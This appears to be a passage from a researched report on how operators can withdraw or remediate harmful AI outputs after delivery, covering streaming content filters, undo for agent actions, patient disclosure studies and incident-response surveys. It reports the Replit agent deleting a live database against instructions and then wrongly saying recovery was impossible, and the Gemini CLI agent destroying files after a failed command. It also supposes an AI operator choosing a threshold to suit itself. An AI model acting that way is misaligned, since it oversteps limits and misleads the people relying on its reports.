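On the day of the flash crash, exchange officials agreed on a cut-off only as the markets closed. They cancelled trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices at least 60% away from the last sale at or before 2:40. This covered 20,761 trades in 326 securities, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments*. FOW noted that many more trades at badly depressed prices stood. Shares in Procter & Gamble fell by about 36% at one point, so even sales at the bottom were not cancelled.

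The officials chose the 60% cut-off after the trades were on record, so traders could not have known it while they were buying and selling, though nothing in these accounts suggests that the officials chose it to favour anyone. A sale at 45% below the reference price stood in 2010, but it would qualify for cancellation under the 30% cut-off that FINRA now uses for events involving 20 or more securities.

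An AI operator would be more tempted to set the threshold for its own convenience, because it would be choosing how much of its own work to redo. Suppose it finds 300 recipients at level 4 and another 12,000 at level 3. If it has not yet chosen a threshold, it could work out how many letters each option would require, then look for reasons to choose level 4 because it requires fewer. It could avoid this by writing down the threshold before it counts the recipients, or by having someone outside the responsible team set it.

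Some later changes to the threshold are legitimate. The threshold for statins fell from 20% to 10% in 2014 for reasons unrelated to the SystmOne error, and NHS England was right to use the new threshold in 2016 because doctors were deciding on current treatment. An operator should also lower its threshold if it learns that a type of error is more dangerous than it had thought. It should record the reason and the date, and apply the new threshold to the next case as well.

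Fixed rules can also leave room for judgement. The Veterans Health Administration's board could depart from its one-in-10,000 guideline. FINRA's officials can consider other factors, such as a system malfunction or breaking news, when they review an isolated trade, but not when an event involves five or more securities. In the largest events they can still choose, in coordination with other regulators, which moment's prices serve as the reference, and that choice can change who qualifies.

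## Whether the output can still be taken back

An operator often can't control how much of the harm is still avoidable. It can't choose how soon a patient opens a letter, for example. But for text that appears while the model is still generating it, and for actions an agent takes on a computer, the operator's design choices, perhaps made months earlier, strongly affect how much harm can still be avoided.

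### Text that appears before a filter has checked it

A chatbot generates its answer in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Many chatbots stream the answer, showing it as the model produces it, so users don't have to wait for the whole thing. This leaves little time to check the text before users see it. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service and runs filters to detect hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, with optional filters for copied text and code. A business that builds a chatbot on Azure can apply these filters in two ways.

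Microsoft's *Content filtering* describes the default mode:

1. Azure holds the model's newest text in a buffer instead of sending it on.
2. The filters check the buffered text.
3. If the text passes, Azure sends it to the business's application, which shows it to the user. If it fails, Azure withholds it and returns an error.
4. Azure repeats these steps with the next chunk until the answer ends.

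The user sees the answer in bursts, and never sees text that the filters reject. The other mode, the asynchronous filter, reverses the order:

1. Azure sends each token to the application at once, and the user sees it.
2. The filters check the same text slightly later.
3. Azure sends the application separate messages, with no new text, that give the results for each stretch of the answer.
4. If the filters find a violation, Azure sends a signal and stops the answer.
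5. The application removes the offending text from the screen, if its developers have written the code to do so.

Microsoft guarantees the signal within about 1,000 characters (roughly 170 English words) of the violation. It strongly recommends that applications act on these messages, for example by redacting text, but leaves that work to the customer.

In Microsoft's sample, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude" and they begin to appear. Azure then reports that characters 65 to 1,056 contain no hate, sexual content, violence or self-harm. The next message flags the same characters as protected material and ends the answer. An application that treated the first message as final approval would leave the lyrics on the screen.

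Microsoft's *Content streaming* recommends the default mode when a business needs maximum safety, must filter text before anyone sees it, or cannot remove text later. Its example is a customer-facing chatbot in a regulated industry. It recommends the asynchronous filter when speed is critical and the business can redact text, has other safety controls, and accepts late warnings. Its examples are internal programming tools and creative-writing assistants.

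Microsoft at first limited the asynchronous filter to customers it had approved, because harmful text that the default mode would have blocked might reach users (Zarfati, 2023, *Announcing new AI Safety & Responsible AI features in Azure OpenAI Service*). The filter is now open to all customers, but Microsoft's commitment to protect them against copyright claims may not apply if Azure flags copied text only after delivering it.

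Other companies offer a similar choice. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* and AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* both describe the slower, checked mode as the default.

### Deciding in advance

Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers a month, 500 of which contain text the filters would reject. If buffering adds half a second to each answer, users wait a total of 500,000 seconds to spare 500 people that text, or about 17 minutes for each person spared, spread over 2,000 answers. The operator should buffer if seeing the text is worse, on average, than those 17 minutes of waiting.

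Now suppose the application can redact text and that redaction undoes 60% of the harm. Buffering would then prevent only the other 40%, so the delay would be justified only if seeing the text were at least as bad as about 42 minutes of waiting. The harm might be less than that in a creative-writing tool, but it would probably be far greater in a chatbot for teenagers with eating disorders.

The operator has to make this comparison before it knows which answers will be harmful. Once the asynchronous filter reports a violation, the operator can no longer hold the text back, but it can redact it if its developers have built that feature.

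Redaction also works only where the application controls what happens to the text. A voice assistant may already have read it aloud, or another program may have copied it. A reader may also remember text after it disappears from the screen. Silent removal won't satisfy anyone who thinks recipients have a claim to know, but the application could leave a short note explaining what it removed and why.

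Buffering doesn't eliminate the need for remediation. A wrong tax deadline contains no hate or violence, so it passes the filters in either mode. If the filtering system is down or too slow, Azure also completes the request without filtering and reports an error. An operator that saves those errors can later find the unfiltered answers and check them.

### Filters that stop an answer partway

A filter that works on unfinished answers leaves less text to withdraw. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, trained one on about 29,000 prompt-response pairs with labels for harmful words. It scores each token as the model produces it and stops the answer after a set number of harmful tokens.

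The largest version of the filter caught 97% of harmful responses. On average, the filter needed only the first 18% of the tokens. Harmful responses in the dataset averaged about 416 words, so a user would typically have seen around 75 words before the stop. The filter stopped about half of the harmful responses within the first 10% of their length, but nearly a fifth ran past 30%. Users would have received in full the 3% that the filter missed.

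Earlier filters could also catch harm early, but they raised many false alarms. Li and colleagues trained a model of the same size on complete responses and applied it to unfinished ones. It caught 98% of the harmful responses but also stopped 37% of the harmless ones, while their own filter stopped only about 2% of harmless responses. An operator can adjust the balance by changing how many harmful tokens the filter must find before stopping a response. As that number rose, the share of stopped responses that were harmful increased from about 84% to 98%, but the share of harmful responses caught fell from 99% to 91%. A higher number also means that users see more of a harmful answer before it stops. Automated systems labeled the data for this test, so the results might differ in real conversations.

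In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) trained a filter to predict how harmful an unfinished answer will become. For each unfinished text in the training data, four language models wrote possible continuations, and a fifth scored how harmful they were. The filter learned to predict the average score, so it can react to "To build a bomb, first you must" before any instructions appear. It stopped 92.6% of 813 unsafe responses by the end of the first unsafe sentence and another 2.5% later. It missed the remaining 4.9%, or about 40 responses.

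The filters tested took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision, less time than the language models in the comparison needed to produce a token. An application could therefore hold back each token until it is checked, with little visible delay, which would make the choice between speed and checking much less important.

Some harm becomes clear only gradually. In one test in *ADTGuard* (2026), a model used reassuring language to give a series of suggestions for ridiculing someone. The filter's risk score rose as the suggestions accumulated, crossing the limit at token 105 of 236. The filter blocked six more suggestions, but the first four had already appeared. Holding back one token at a time would not have stopped those four, but holding back the whole answer would have. *SentGuard* (2026), which checks a sentence at a time, cut an average of 64 to 451 tokens from unsafe responses,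 depending on the test. Someone still has to decide whether to withdraw the text that appeared before the cut.

### Undo, compensation and irreversible actions

An AI agent can move files, send messages and spend money, so withdrawing its output may mean changing something in the world. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes these changes from the agent's own working information, which an operator can always rewind by deleting the latest part. It divides actions that change the world into three groups:

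- Reversible actions have an exact inverse. An example in *Task-State Governance* (2026) is ticking a box on a form that nobody has submitted.
- Compensable actions have no exact inverse, but a second action can leave things in an acceptable state. A refund can make up for a mistaken payment, although the payer may have gone a week without the money.
- Irreversible actions have no compensation, or none at a reasonable price. If the wrong person has read an email, sending an apology doesn't make them forget its contents.

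The same mistake can move from one group to another as time passes. A bank can cancel a payment that it has not yet processed. Once the payment has gone through, someone has to issue a refund. If the recipient has disappeared with the money, the operator can still compensate the payer, but only by taking the loss itself. An operator that would rather not pay has a reason to call the action irreversible, so it should record whether reversing the action is impossible or too expensive.

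Labels on an agent's tools are an uncertain guide to whether an action can be undone. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) rated the reversibility of 536 tools, the functions an agent can call to do things such as edit a file or change access rights. Their rules account for how the agent uses the tool, since writing a new file is easy to undo but overwriting an old one may not be. Their draft ratings differed from those implied by the tools' built-in labels for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. Their own ratings are uncertain too, since a reviewer working with AI help approved ratings for 148 tools and only 75 of these matched theirs.

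Even imperfect ratings can help an operator decide when an agent should ask permission. In recorded runs, Waghmare and Sufi could link a successful attack to a particular action in 29 cases, and a guard based on the ratings held back that action in all of them. A simpler rule that only separated reading from writing held it back in 18. The guard added nine requests for approval across 1,209 harmless runs, which seems a small burden for a chance to stop an action that nobody can undo.

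An undo button can make people think they have repaired more than they have. Suppose an agent schedules a meeting by mistake and emails invitations to 40 people. Pressing "undo" might remove the meeting from the calendar but leave the invitations in their inboxes. *Task-State Governance* proposes a screen that previews which steps the system can restore and marks the effects it cannot reverse automatically. The user would then know to write to the 40 people.

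### What has to exist beforehand

Anyone trying to restore a deleted file needs a copy of it. Vanlightly recommends several safeguards that database engineers already use, including these three:

- An operation log records each action before the system carries it out, so that people can see what happened and in what order.
- Versioned data keeps the old version whenever something changes.
- Separate read-only backups give people something to restore if the agent damages the main system.

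The safeguards work best together. If an agent deletes the record for customer number 4,812, a log shows which record is missing, but not the customer's address. A backup contains the address, but an agent with permission to delete backups could destroy that too, so the backup should be separate and read-only.

If the agent acted on stored information that turned out to be false, the operator also needs to know which decisions relied on it. *Always-On Agents* explains that a system has to record this link when the agent acts. Otherwise, an operator who discovers a bad memory can delete it but won't know which decisions to repair. The survey found even fewer systems that could undo external effects, such as payments and deletions, than systems with other kinds of rollback.

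Restoring old data can cause harm of its own. Suppose an agent deletes a shop's customer records at 10 a.m. and staff notice at 4 p.m. Restoring last night's backup would bring back the customer records but erase the day's orders, unless the shop can replay them from a log. In experiments with files, databases and web browsers, Waghmare and Sufi also found that recovery depended on both what the system had saved and what had changed since. The avoidable share of the harm can therefore fall even while the backup remains intact.

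### When the agent is wrong about recovery

In July 2025, an AI agent made by Replit, which makes tools for building software, deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur. Lemkin had told it not to change anything. According to Vanlightly, who retold Lemkin's posts, the agent then told him that a rollback was impossible and the data was gone forever. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and got his data back.

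Much of the harm could still be avoided, but anyone who relied on the agent's answer would have concluded that none of it could and given up. Trying the rollback was far more useful than asking the agent about it, though a cautious operator would try it on a copy first.

A second case shows the opposite mistake. A user asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as though it had worked. Trying to move the files one by one into the nonexistent folder destroyed them. When the user asked the agent to undo the move, it looked for the files in that folder and could not recover them. The user deleted his post about the incident, so Vanlightly's retelling is the main evidence.

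Vanlightly concludes that agents may be poor at repairing their own damage, because the failure that caused the damage can also spoil the repair. Two incidents are too few to show how often this happens, but they are a good reason to keep recovery tools outside the agent and let a person use them.

### How people want an agent to repair damage

*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, published in April 2026, is more optimistic about agents, provided they have help choosing a plan. The researchers treat recovery as an optimisation problem. The computer starts in a harmful state, and the agent takes a series of actions, *τ*, that should end in a safe one. A score, *R*(*τ*), represents how well people think the recovery went. The agent should choose its way of acting to

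maximise E[*R*(*τ*)], subject to *s* ∈ *S*,

where E is the expected value, *s* is the final state and *S* is the set of safe states. In other words, reaching safety is a requirement, and people's preferences decide between the ways of getting there. A state can count as safe if the agent has repaired the harm only as far as possible.

In the researchers' example, an agent installs a software update that secretly adds the computer to a network used for attacks. The agent could disconnect the computer and stop the malicious program within moments. It could instead restore the whole system from a backup, or wipe the disk, reinstall everything, change every password and check the other computers on the network. All three options might make the system safe, but they differ greatly in speed and thoroughness.

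To find out what people value, the researchers first asked 20 people with programming skills to compare pairs of recovery plans and explain their choices. From 40 responses they drew eight criteria:

- how thoroughly the plan deals with all the harm
- how well it keeps to the main problem
- how likely it is to work
- how quickly someone could carry it out
- how well it prevents a recurrence
- whether it avoids new harm
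- how well it keeps people informed
- whether it respects the user's choices

The researchers then collected 1,130 judgments, each comparing two plans for the same invented incident. People tended to prefer fast, tightly targeted repairs, even if they were less thorough or did less for long-term prevention. Communication and respect for the user's choices mattered more in incidents involving mental health support, while speed mattered more in city traffic routing.

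This preference is sensible when little is at stake, but an operator should be careful about applying it to serious harm. Suppose a quick repair costs £50 and prevents 70% of the expected harm, while a thorough one costs £2,000 and prevents 95%. If the expected harm is £1,000, the quick repair has a net benefit of £650 and the thorough one has a net loss of £1,050. If the expected harm is £20,000, their net benefits are £13,950 and £17,000. The thorough repair is better once the expected harm exceeds £7,800. The study's participants were also judging incidents that had happened to someone else, and people who would suffer from a recurrence might care more about preventing one.

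The judges often disagreed. Two people independently rated 130 of the pairs, and their agreement was only 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If this figure describes their choice between two plans, with 50% agreement expected by chance, they chose the same plan about 57.5% of the time. The researchers attribute this to real differences in values, which is plausible, but hurried judgments or pairs of almost equally good plans could produce the same figure. An operator should therefore treat the average preference as a starting point and, if possible, ask the affected person which repair they want.

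### The BackBench tests

The researchers built BackBench, a set of 50 recovery tasks on virtual computers, to test whether these judgments could improve an agent's repairs. The tasks cover loss of access, financial harm, damaged data, deliberate misuse and security failures. The agent has 15 steps to finish some tasks and 50 to finish others. In one task, an agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee information in a public chat channel. It has to delete the message, check who still has access, send the file to the right channel and explain the mistake.

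The researchers compared three approaches, all using Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, to carry out the repair. In the first, the model worked without help. In the second, it had ten candidate plans, and another language model chose among them using the eight criteria. The third also started with ten plans, but a small model trained on the 1,130 judgments chose among them.

People then compared the completed repairs in pairs, and the researchers converted their choices into Elo points, a rating system used in chess. The approach trained on human judgments scored 120 points above the unaided model, which means people would prefer its repair about 67% of the time. It scored 45 points above the approach that used written criteria, which means people would prefer its repair about 56% of the time. Its advantage over the unaided model was greatest when the agent had only 15 steps.

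These figures measure which repair people preferred, not how much harm it undid. A repair could win a comparison simply because the alternative was worse, and the researchers describe the unaided agents' repairs as slow and unsafe. More recent models may need less help. Still, it is encouraging that only 1,130 judgments were enough to produce repairs that other people preferred, even though agreement between the judges was low.

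*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* assumes that someone or something has already detected the harm. The researchers chose this assumption to study recovery separately from detection, but it removes much of the difficulty an operator faces. The agent in the spreadsheet task starts out knowing that it posted the file in the wrong place. A real operator might learn of the mistake a month later, when deleting the message would not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

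The tests also cover only cases where the agent is expected to attempt a recovery. Every task begins with harm to repair, and the agent never has to decide whether that harm is serious enough to justify the effort and the risk of making things worse. An operator could add "do nothing" to the ten candidate plans, but the small model would be poor at evaluating that option because it was trained only on comparisons between repair plans.

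## Whether corrections reach people and help them

An operator that can't undo a bad output itself has to find the consumer and deliver a notice, and the consumer has to believe the notice and still have time to act. Hospitals and screening programmes offer useful evidence on these stages, though their notices were about unclean equipment and missed appointments rather than AI outputs.

### How the avoidable share shrinks

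Suppose a wrong output will harm 100 people unless someone corrects it. If the operator finds 80% of them, 80% of those read the notice, 80% of those believe it, and 80% of those can still act, the correction helps

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 100 ≈ 41 people.

So an operator has to do fairly well at every stage to reach even the 40% avoidable share in the earlier worked example of 10,000 bad outputs. The rates in this table are invented.

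| Success rates | Found | Read the notice | Believe it | Can still act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% at every stage | 80 | 64 | 51 | 41 |
| 70% at every stage | 70 | 49 | 34 | 24 |
| 80%, 50%, 80%, 60% | 80 | 40 | 32 | 19 |

The expected harm in that example was £200,000. With an 80% success rate at each stage, the operator would send 8,000 notices at a total cost of £56,000, including side harm, and avoid about £82,000 of harm. At 70%, it would send 7,000 notices for £51,500 and avoid only about £48,000.

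An operator usually gains most by improving its weakest stage. In the last row, getting 60% of people to read the notice instead of 50% would help about four more people, while finding 90% of people instead of 80% would help about two more.

The calculation assumes that people at high risk are as easy to reach as everyone else. A notice about a medicine might reach 90% of healthy users but only 40% of seriously ill users, who may be too unwell to check their email. The operator would then prevent much less harm than it would expect from its overall figures.

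### Finding people and getting them to act

Many patients act on a notice when a hospital makes it easy. Researchers at the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), whose policy is to tell patients by default, studied 9,638 patients at five hospitals who might have been exposed to blood-borne viruses. They compared these patients with 45,274 others, some from the same hospitals at an earlier date and some from nearby hospitals. The notices were associated with a rise of 73 to 77 percentage points in testing for HIV, hepatitis B and hepatitis C. But African-American patients were significantly less likely than white patients to return to the VHA for testing.

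These hospitals had their patients' names and addresses, and the possible diseases were frightening. An AI company that emails users about a wrong tax deadline should expect a weaker response.

Even hospitals can miss affected patients when they first send notices. Maguire and colleagues interviewed patients, staff and leaders about nine VHA events. They found that some hospitals had to send several rounds of notices because staff had overlooked some patients in the first review or had learned something new that widened the group at risk.

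The measure of success for a product recall is its completion rate, the share of recalled products that owners have had repaired, replaced or refunded. A high rate for cars would be weak evidence about online services, because governments keep registers of car owners and a garage can check for outstanding recalls whenever a car comes in. A faulty car also stays dangerous until someone repairs it, so a notice that arrives a year late can still help, whereas a wrong answer about a visa may do all its harm within a week.

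### Believing a correction

A recipient can accept that an answer was wrong and still be influenced by it. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. In a typical experiment, people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentions paint and gas cylinders in a cupboard, and a later one explains that the cupboard was empty. Many readers remember the correction but still mention the paint when asked why there was so much smoke. They do this less if the correction gives another cause, such as arson.

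Suppose a woman asks a chatbot why her electricity bill has doubled, and it says her old fridge is the cause. A month later the operator tells her the answer was wrong. She has no other explanation, so she may still suspect the fridge and replace it. A more useful notice would tell her that the bill covered two months instead of one. If the operator doesn't know the real cause, it could at least suggest that she check the dates on the bill before buying anything.

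The clinical AI systems in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* also did better when given an explanation than when given only a rejection. People and AI systems may respond to explanations for different reasons, but telling either one only that "our earlier answer was incorrect" is a poor choice.

### Wording the notice

Elwy, Maguire and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Communication After Health Care Exposures*, tested wording with 997 American veterans who had recently used VHA care. Each imagined being Mr Jones, a 52-year-old who learns that staff did not properly clean the equipment for his colonoscopy. The researchers randomly assigned each veteran to one of six versions of the story.

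In the lower-risk versions, staff had missed one cleaning step, the hospital called the risk "very low", and testing was optional. In the higher-risk versions, staff had missed two steps, experts recommended testing, and Mr Jones had to take precautions, such as not donating blood, until he had his results. The versions also varied in whether he heard by phone and then letter, by letter and then phone, or through a social media announcement followed by both.

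Veterans who read a higher-risk version thought infection was more likely, were more likely to want testing, and felt that the hospital had done more to help them understand their health. Some who read a lower-risk version complained that the hospital was downplaying the danger. The order of calls and letters did not clearly affect the ratings, though in written comments many preferred a phone call from someone the patient already knew.

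The higher-risk versions differed from the others in several ways, so the experiment can't show whether people responded to the clear instructions or to the greater danger. An operator could reasonably copy the instructions, but should not exaggerate a small risk to get more people to act.

Trust in the VHA was about the same whichever version people read, which suggests that wording and channel have little effect on trust. Elwy and colleagues concluded that health leaders could feel assured about being open. But every veteran in the experiment read about a notice, so the results cannot show how trust would compare if the hospital had told patients nothing.

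### How patients and staff reacted

Maguire and colleagues spoke to patients who had received real notices. Most disliked getting the news by certified letter and would have preferred a phone call followed by an ordinary letter. Many had already seen the story in the media. They wanted enough detail to judge their own risk, and some found the two-week wait for test results stressful.

Some patients trusted the VHA less afterwards, particularly if they had already had bad experiences with it, while others trusted it more. One was pleased that the hospital had caught the mistake and thought the clinic was now cleaner. Several were glad to have been told even though the news had distressed them, which supports the idea that being told has some value apart from preventing harm.

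Staff suffered too. Some heard about the event from the news and relied on rumours because their managers had told them little. Others feared for their jobs, and three of the nine hospitals changed leaders during or after the disclosure. Managers worried that employees would be less willing to report future mistakes.

The interviews may have missed some of the worst reactions. Researchers spoke to patients and families at only four of the nine hospitals, partly because some directors thought interviews would disrupt people still recovering.

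A notice can also discourage people from getting care they need. In the study of five hospitals, patients notified about dental equipment used less preventive and restorative dental care over the following year, though they had returned to VHA dentists by 18 months. Notified patients were also more likely to use hospitals outside the VHA. Similarly, someone who learns that a health chatbot gave bad advice about one medicine might start to ignore its good advice about another. An operator could reduce this harm by explaining which answers the fault did not affect.

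### What the VHA changed

The research led to scripts, checklists and tracking sheets for hospitals that have to notify many patients. The VHA also added two of the researchers to the team that decides whether an event requires large-scale disclosure (Elwy, Maguire and colleagues, 2021, *From implementation to sustainment*). Between January 2016 and October 2019, this team reviewed 188 events, including software problems. Many led to look-backs and notices, covering more than 10,000 patients in total.

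The first version of the guidance was 65 pages long, which was too much for managers during a crisis. One leader said the VHA already had plenty of toolkits and people needed help instead. The researchers trained staff by phone and video, and later put the material online so employees could use only the parts they needed.

The researchers evaluated the guidance by using it in two real disclosures and interviewing eight people who had helped carry them out. The interviewees found it useful and reassuring. Nobody asked the patients whether the notices were any clearer, so the evaluation is weak evidence that the guidance helped the people it was meant to protect.

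### The English breast screening letters

On May 2, 2018, Jeremy Hunt, then Britain's Health Secretary, told Parliament that a computer failure had left an estimated 450,000 women in England without an invitation to their final breast screening. He said that between 135 and 270 of them might have had their lives shortened. Public Health England, which led the response, began writing to affected women. It automatically invited those under 72 to another screening, and older women could ask for one.

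Seven months later, the Independent Breast Screening Review (2018) reported that the IT systems had broadly worked as intended. The programme had for decades sent invitations by calendar year, so many women had their final screening at 68 or 69. But a 2013 document called for screening until women reached 71, which the reviewers believed was an unnoticed drafting error. Public Health England treated the document as official policy and applied it even to women who had passed the age limit before it was written. The reviewers concluded that if the document had not changed the policy or what women could expect, most of these women had not missed anything.

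The number of women changed repeatedly.

| Date in 2018 | Number of women | What the number represents |
|---|---|---|
| March | About 206,000 | Estimate based on about 30% of screening centres |
| May 2 | 450,000 | Highest possible figure, including some who had moved or died |
| May 18 | 195,565 | Women registered with a GP in England whom the agency had contacted |
| June 4 | Up to 174,000 | Revised estimate, with up to 130,000 still alive |
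| Later | About 122,000 | Women offered another screening after further revision |
| December | About 5,000 | Women who should have had an invitation but did not |

By June 4, the estimate of affected women still alive was about 65,000 lower than the number Public Health England had already contacted.

The government also lowered its estimate of deaths. A month after the announcement, it thought that fewer than 75 women might have had their lives shortened, according to Digital Health's *Hunt reveals revised breast cancer IT scandal figures* (2018). The first figure had already caused alarm. In *Breast screening error*, written for the charity Cancer Research UK, Hiom (2018) called the statistics misleading and argued that women needed reassurance. Given the continued influence effect, some women may have kept the higher number in mind after the revision.

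In a survey for the review, a fifth of respondents said they had not been concerned when they learned of the missed invitation, but many felt let down, anxious or angry. Women with breast cancer wondered whether earlier screening would have spared them harsher treatment. Most respondents said their trust in the programme had not fallen. Only about 2% of the women replied (2,496 of about 122,000), so their answers may not represent the rest.

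The exercise also put screening staff under strain. They learned of the problem on the day of the public announcement, and it took at least two weeks for every unit to receive its list of women. Staff worked evenings and weekends to fit in the extra appointments. The national helpline sometimes gave incorrect advice. A ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2018) reported that the helpline had taken over 46,000 calls by early June and that 26,774 women had received appointments. That was about 14% of the women contacted in England, only two weeks after the agency finished contacting them.

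The 5,000 women missed an invitation mainly because of scheduling mismatches and manual errors in using complicated software. Public Health England contacted about 38 other women for each of them. If only the 5,000 could benefit, the average benefit to each of them had to be at least 38 times the average harm to each of the others for the letters to do as much good as harm.

The true balance is harder to calculate because the other women could have an extra screening too. The extra screening might have found some cancers early, but it might also have led to treatment for cancers that would never have caused trouble. The Independent Breast Screening Review noted a lack of evidence on whether screening is effective for women over 70. An operator that offers a remedy should therefore ask whether it works, as well as whether people will accept it.

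The *Independent Breast Screening Review* recommended that health bodies involve the people responsible for the IT in any investigation and tell front-line staff as early as possible. Ministers accepted all of the recommendations, according to the UK government's response.

### What each view can take from this

Someone weighing harm against cost cannot assume that sending a notice prevents the harm. An operator could first notify the 500 people at highest risk and count how many open the notice and take the recommended step within two days. If few do, it could telephone the rest. Notifying the people at highest risk first keeps the trial from delaying the most urgent notices.

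The VHA's testing figures are evidence against the view that operators should leave delivered outputs alone because corrections rarely achieve anything. The breast screening letters give that view better support, but only for the narrower rule that operators should not correct an output without good reason to think it was wrong.

People who believe that everyone affected has a claim to know should accept that rule too, since a mistaken notice gives its recipient another false belief. They might object that some people will be harmed while they wait for the checks, but Public Health England spent more than three months investigating and still misunderstood the problem. Researchers running a trial within the screening programme had told the agency that the algorithm was not excluding anyone and matched the way the programme worked, and a member of its own quality assurance team had given similar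 advice. Taking both warnings seriously might have prevented thousands of needless letters without delaying the useful ones.

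## What AI companies have done about harmful outputs already delivered

Public Health England contacted many women who had not missed a screening invitation. Reports of AI incidents suggest that AI companies more often err by doing too little. They usually comment publicly and sometimes change the system, but they seldom do much for people who already have the harmful output. Most of the evidence comes from news coverage, which is a poor guide to how often companies act when they should.

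### Responses to 1,060 incidents

Xiao and colleagues took their incidents from the AIAAIC repository, a public collection that volunteers compile mainly from news reports. Three researchers read the summaries and used a sample of 200 incidents to draw up a list of ten kinds of response. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, then applied the list to the whole collection. For each incident, it first extracted who had done what, then identified which of the ten responses had occurred and cited evidence. When people checked a sample of 200 incidents, the model had identified the responses correctly 87% of the time and who had made them 79% of the time.

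AI companies were behind most of the responses in five of the ten categories.

| Response | Incidents | Share of all incidents | Incidents in which an AI company did this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement by those responsible | 541 | 51% | 489 |
| Removal of content or product recall | 121 | 11% | 97 |
| Change to the AI's design or development | 112 | 11% | 109 |
| Compensation | 65 | 6% | 53 |
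| Discontinuing a product or feature | 47 | 4% | 39 |

AI companies made public statements more than four times as often as they changed a design, removed something or paid anyone. A statement could be an apology, a justification or a denial. Xiao and colleagues conclude that most responses are symbolic and few provide a remedy or reform.

Companies rarely changed their designs or paid compensation, though design changes were about twice as common. Reports mentioned no design change in roughly nine incidents out of ten.

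The categories also don't clearly separate forward fixes from retroactive remediation. "Removal or recall" includes both taking down harmful content that people can already see and Tesla's recall of about 50,000 cars to remove an "Assertive" driving mode, which mainly prevented future harm. None of the ten categories covers telling recipients about an error, sending them a corrected answer or reversing a decision. A company that wrote to every affected user would probably appear in the table as having made a statement.

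Even the broad totals depend on how the researchers group the responses. In an earlier version of the study, Xiao and colleagues reported some form of remedy in 15% of incidents. The published figure is 25%, apparently because the researchers now count removals and recalls as remedies instead of reforms.

Small classification errors could also distort the compensation count. If the language model wrongly marked compensation in only 2% of the roughly 1,000 incidents that had none, about 20 of the 65 cases would be false. An error of that size would not explain the large gap between statements and compensation, but it might change how compensation compares with discontinuation.

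### A larger collection of news articles

Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Works?*, used a larger collection of 9,705 news articles from three incident databases, including AIAAIC. They found a response to the incident in 6,893 of them. The other 2,812 (29%) mentioned none, though some operators may have responded after the article was written.

A language model gave each response up to five labels from a list of 32, or 23,994 labels in total. About 40% of these were in categories the researchers had added to an existing list. One new category is "avoidance and denial", for organisations that reject responsibility or dispute that any harm occurred.

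Another new label covers compensation along with taxes, sanctions and trade restrictions, so even an exact count of its use would not show how often operators paid the people they had harmed. None of the new categories is specific to reversing a decision. The researchers counted articles, not incidents, so a widely reported incident can appear in the collection many times.

A long list of responses can contain little for past recipients. In one of their examples, the model extracted nine responses from an article about disturbing videos in the YouTube Kids app. YouTube had apologised, removed more than 50 channels, stopped running advertisements on millions of videos and tightened its enforcement, among other things. Apart from the apology, none of this was for the children who had already watched the videos or for their parents.

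### When people challenge an AI system

Reversals are easier to find among cases where someone fought for them. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, examined 43 cases in which people challenged an AI system or the organisation behind it, through lawsuits, complaints, protests or campaigns. Three researchers coded the outcomes, and a case could have more than one:

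- In six cases, affected people received compensation.
- In five, they got back what they had lost, such as a benefit or a grade.
- In six, the outcome was symbolic or nothing changed.
- In 16, the organisation abandoned the system or feature.
- In five, it repaired the system.

Organisations withdrew or repaired the system in 21 cases, and in 16 of those the researchers recorded neither compensation nor restored losses. That figure overstates how often organisations withdrew or repaired a system without helping the people it had harmed, because some of the 16 cases had no past victims. Apple, for example, cancelled its plan to scan users' photos for child abuse images before launching it. The counts of compensation and restored losses may each be one too high, because both include a wage dispute at McDonald's that the researchers also describe as unresolved.

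The clearest reversal came in August 2020. An algorithm had lowered nearly 40% of A-level grades, which British universities use to choose students, and within days the government restored the grades teachers had given. Pi and colleagues attribute such quick reversals to harm that people could easily see, a clear link to one institution's decision, and an alternative that was easy to adopt. The government already had the teachers' grades, so it did not have to work out a correct result for each student.

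Arkansas took much longer. In 2016, a scoring tool sharply cut home care hours for nearly half of the state's recipients. The state made exceptions for some people who sued but resisted reviewing the whole system. It agreed to pay damages in a 2023 settlement. Making exceptions only for people who complain costs less than reviewing all past decisions, but it leaves out anyone who is too ill to sue or doesn't know that a tool set their hours.

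Winning in court may not be enough either. Idaho agreed in 2017 to replace a tool that set budgets for disabled people's care. In March 2025 a court found the state's health department in contempt for still not having replaced it and appointed someone to supervise the work.

The study contains very little evidence of AI companies reversing the effects of their own wrong answers. Governments ran the systems in Britain, Arkansas and Idaho. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed to the largest payment in the study, at least $1.5 billion, but this was to settle claims that it had used pirated books, not claims about an output it had delivered.

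### The incidents that nobody reports

All three studies rely heavily on publicised cases, which could bias their results in either direction. An operator under public pressure may offer a refund it would otherwise have refused, which would lead the databases to overstate how often operators remedy harm. But operators may also correct thousands of small errors by email or account credit without any journalist noticing, and the databases would miss these corrections.

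Suppose there were 10,000 harmful errors in a year, reporters covered 100 of them, and operators provided a remedy for 25 of those. If operators also provided a remedy for 5% of the unreported errors, the true remedy rate would be 5.2%. If they did so for 60%, it would be almost 60%. An incident database would show 25% in both cases.

The databases also include many incidents in which the operator had no wrong output to correct. Some concern deepfakes that a user made on purpose, the use of copyrighted books in training, or police use of facial recognition. Compensated incidents are a small share of all incidents in the databases, but that share does not measure how often operators failed to remediate harmful outputs that they should have remediated.

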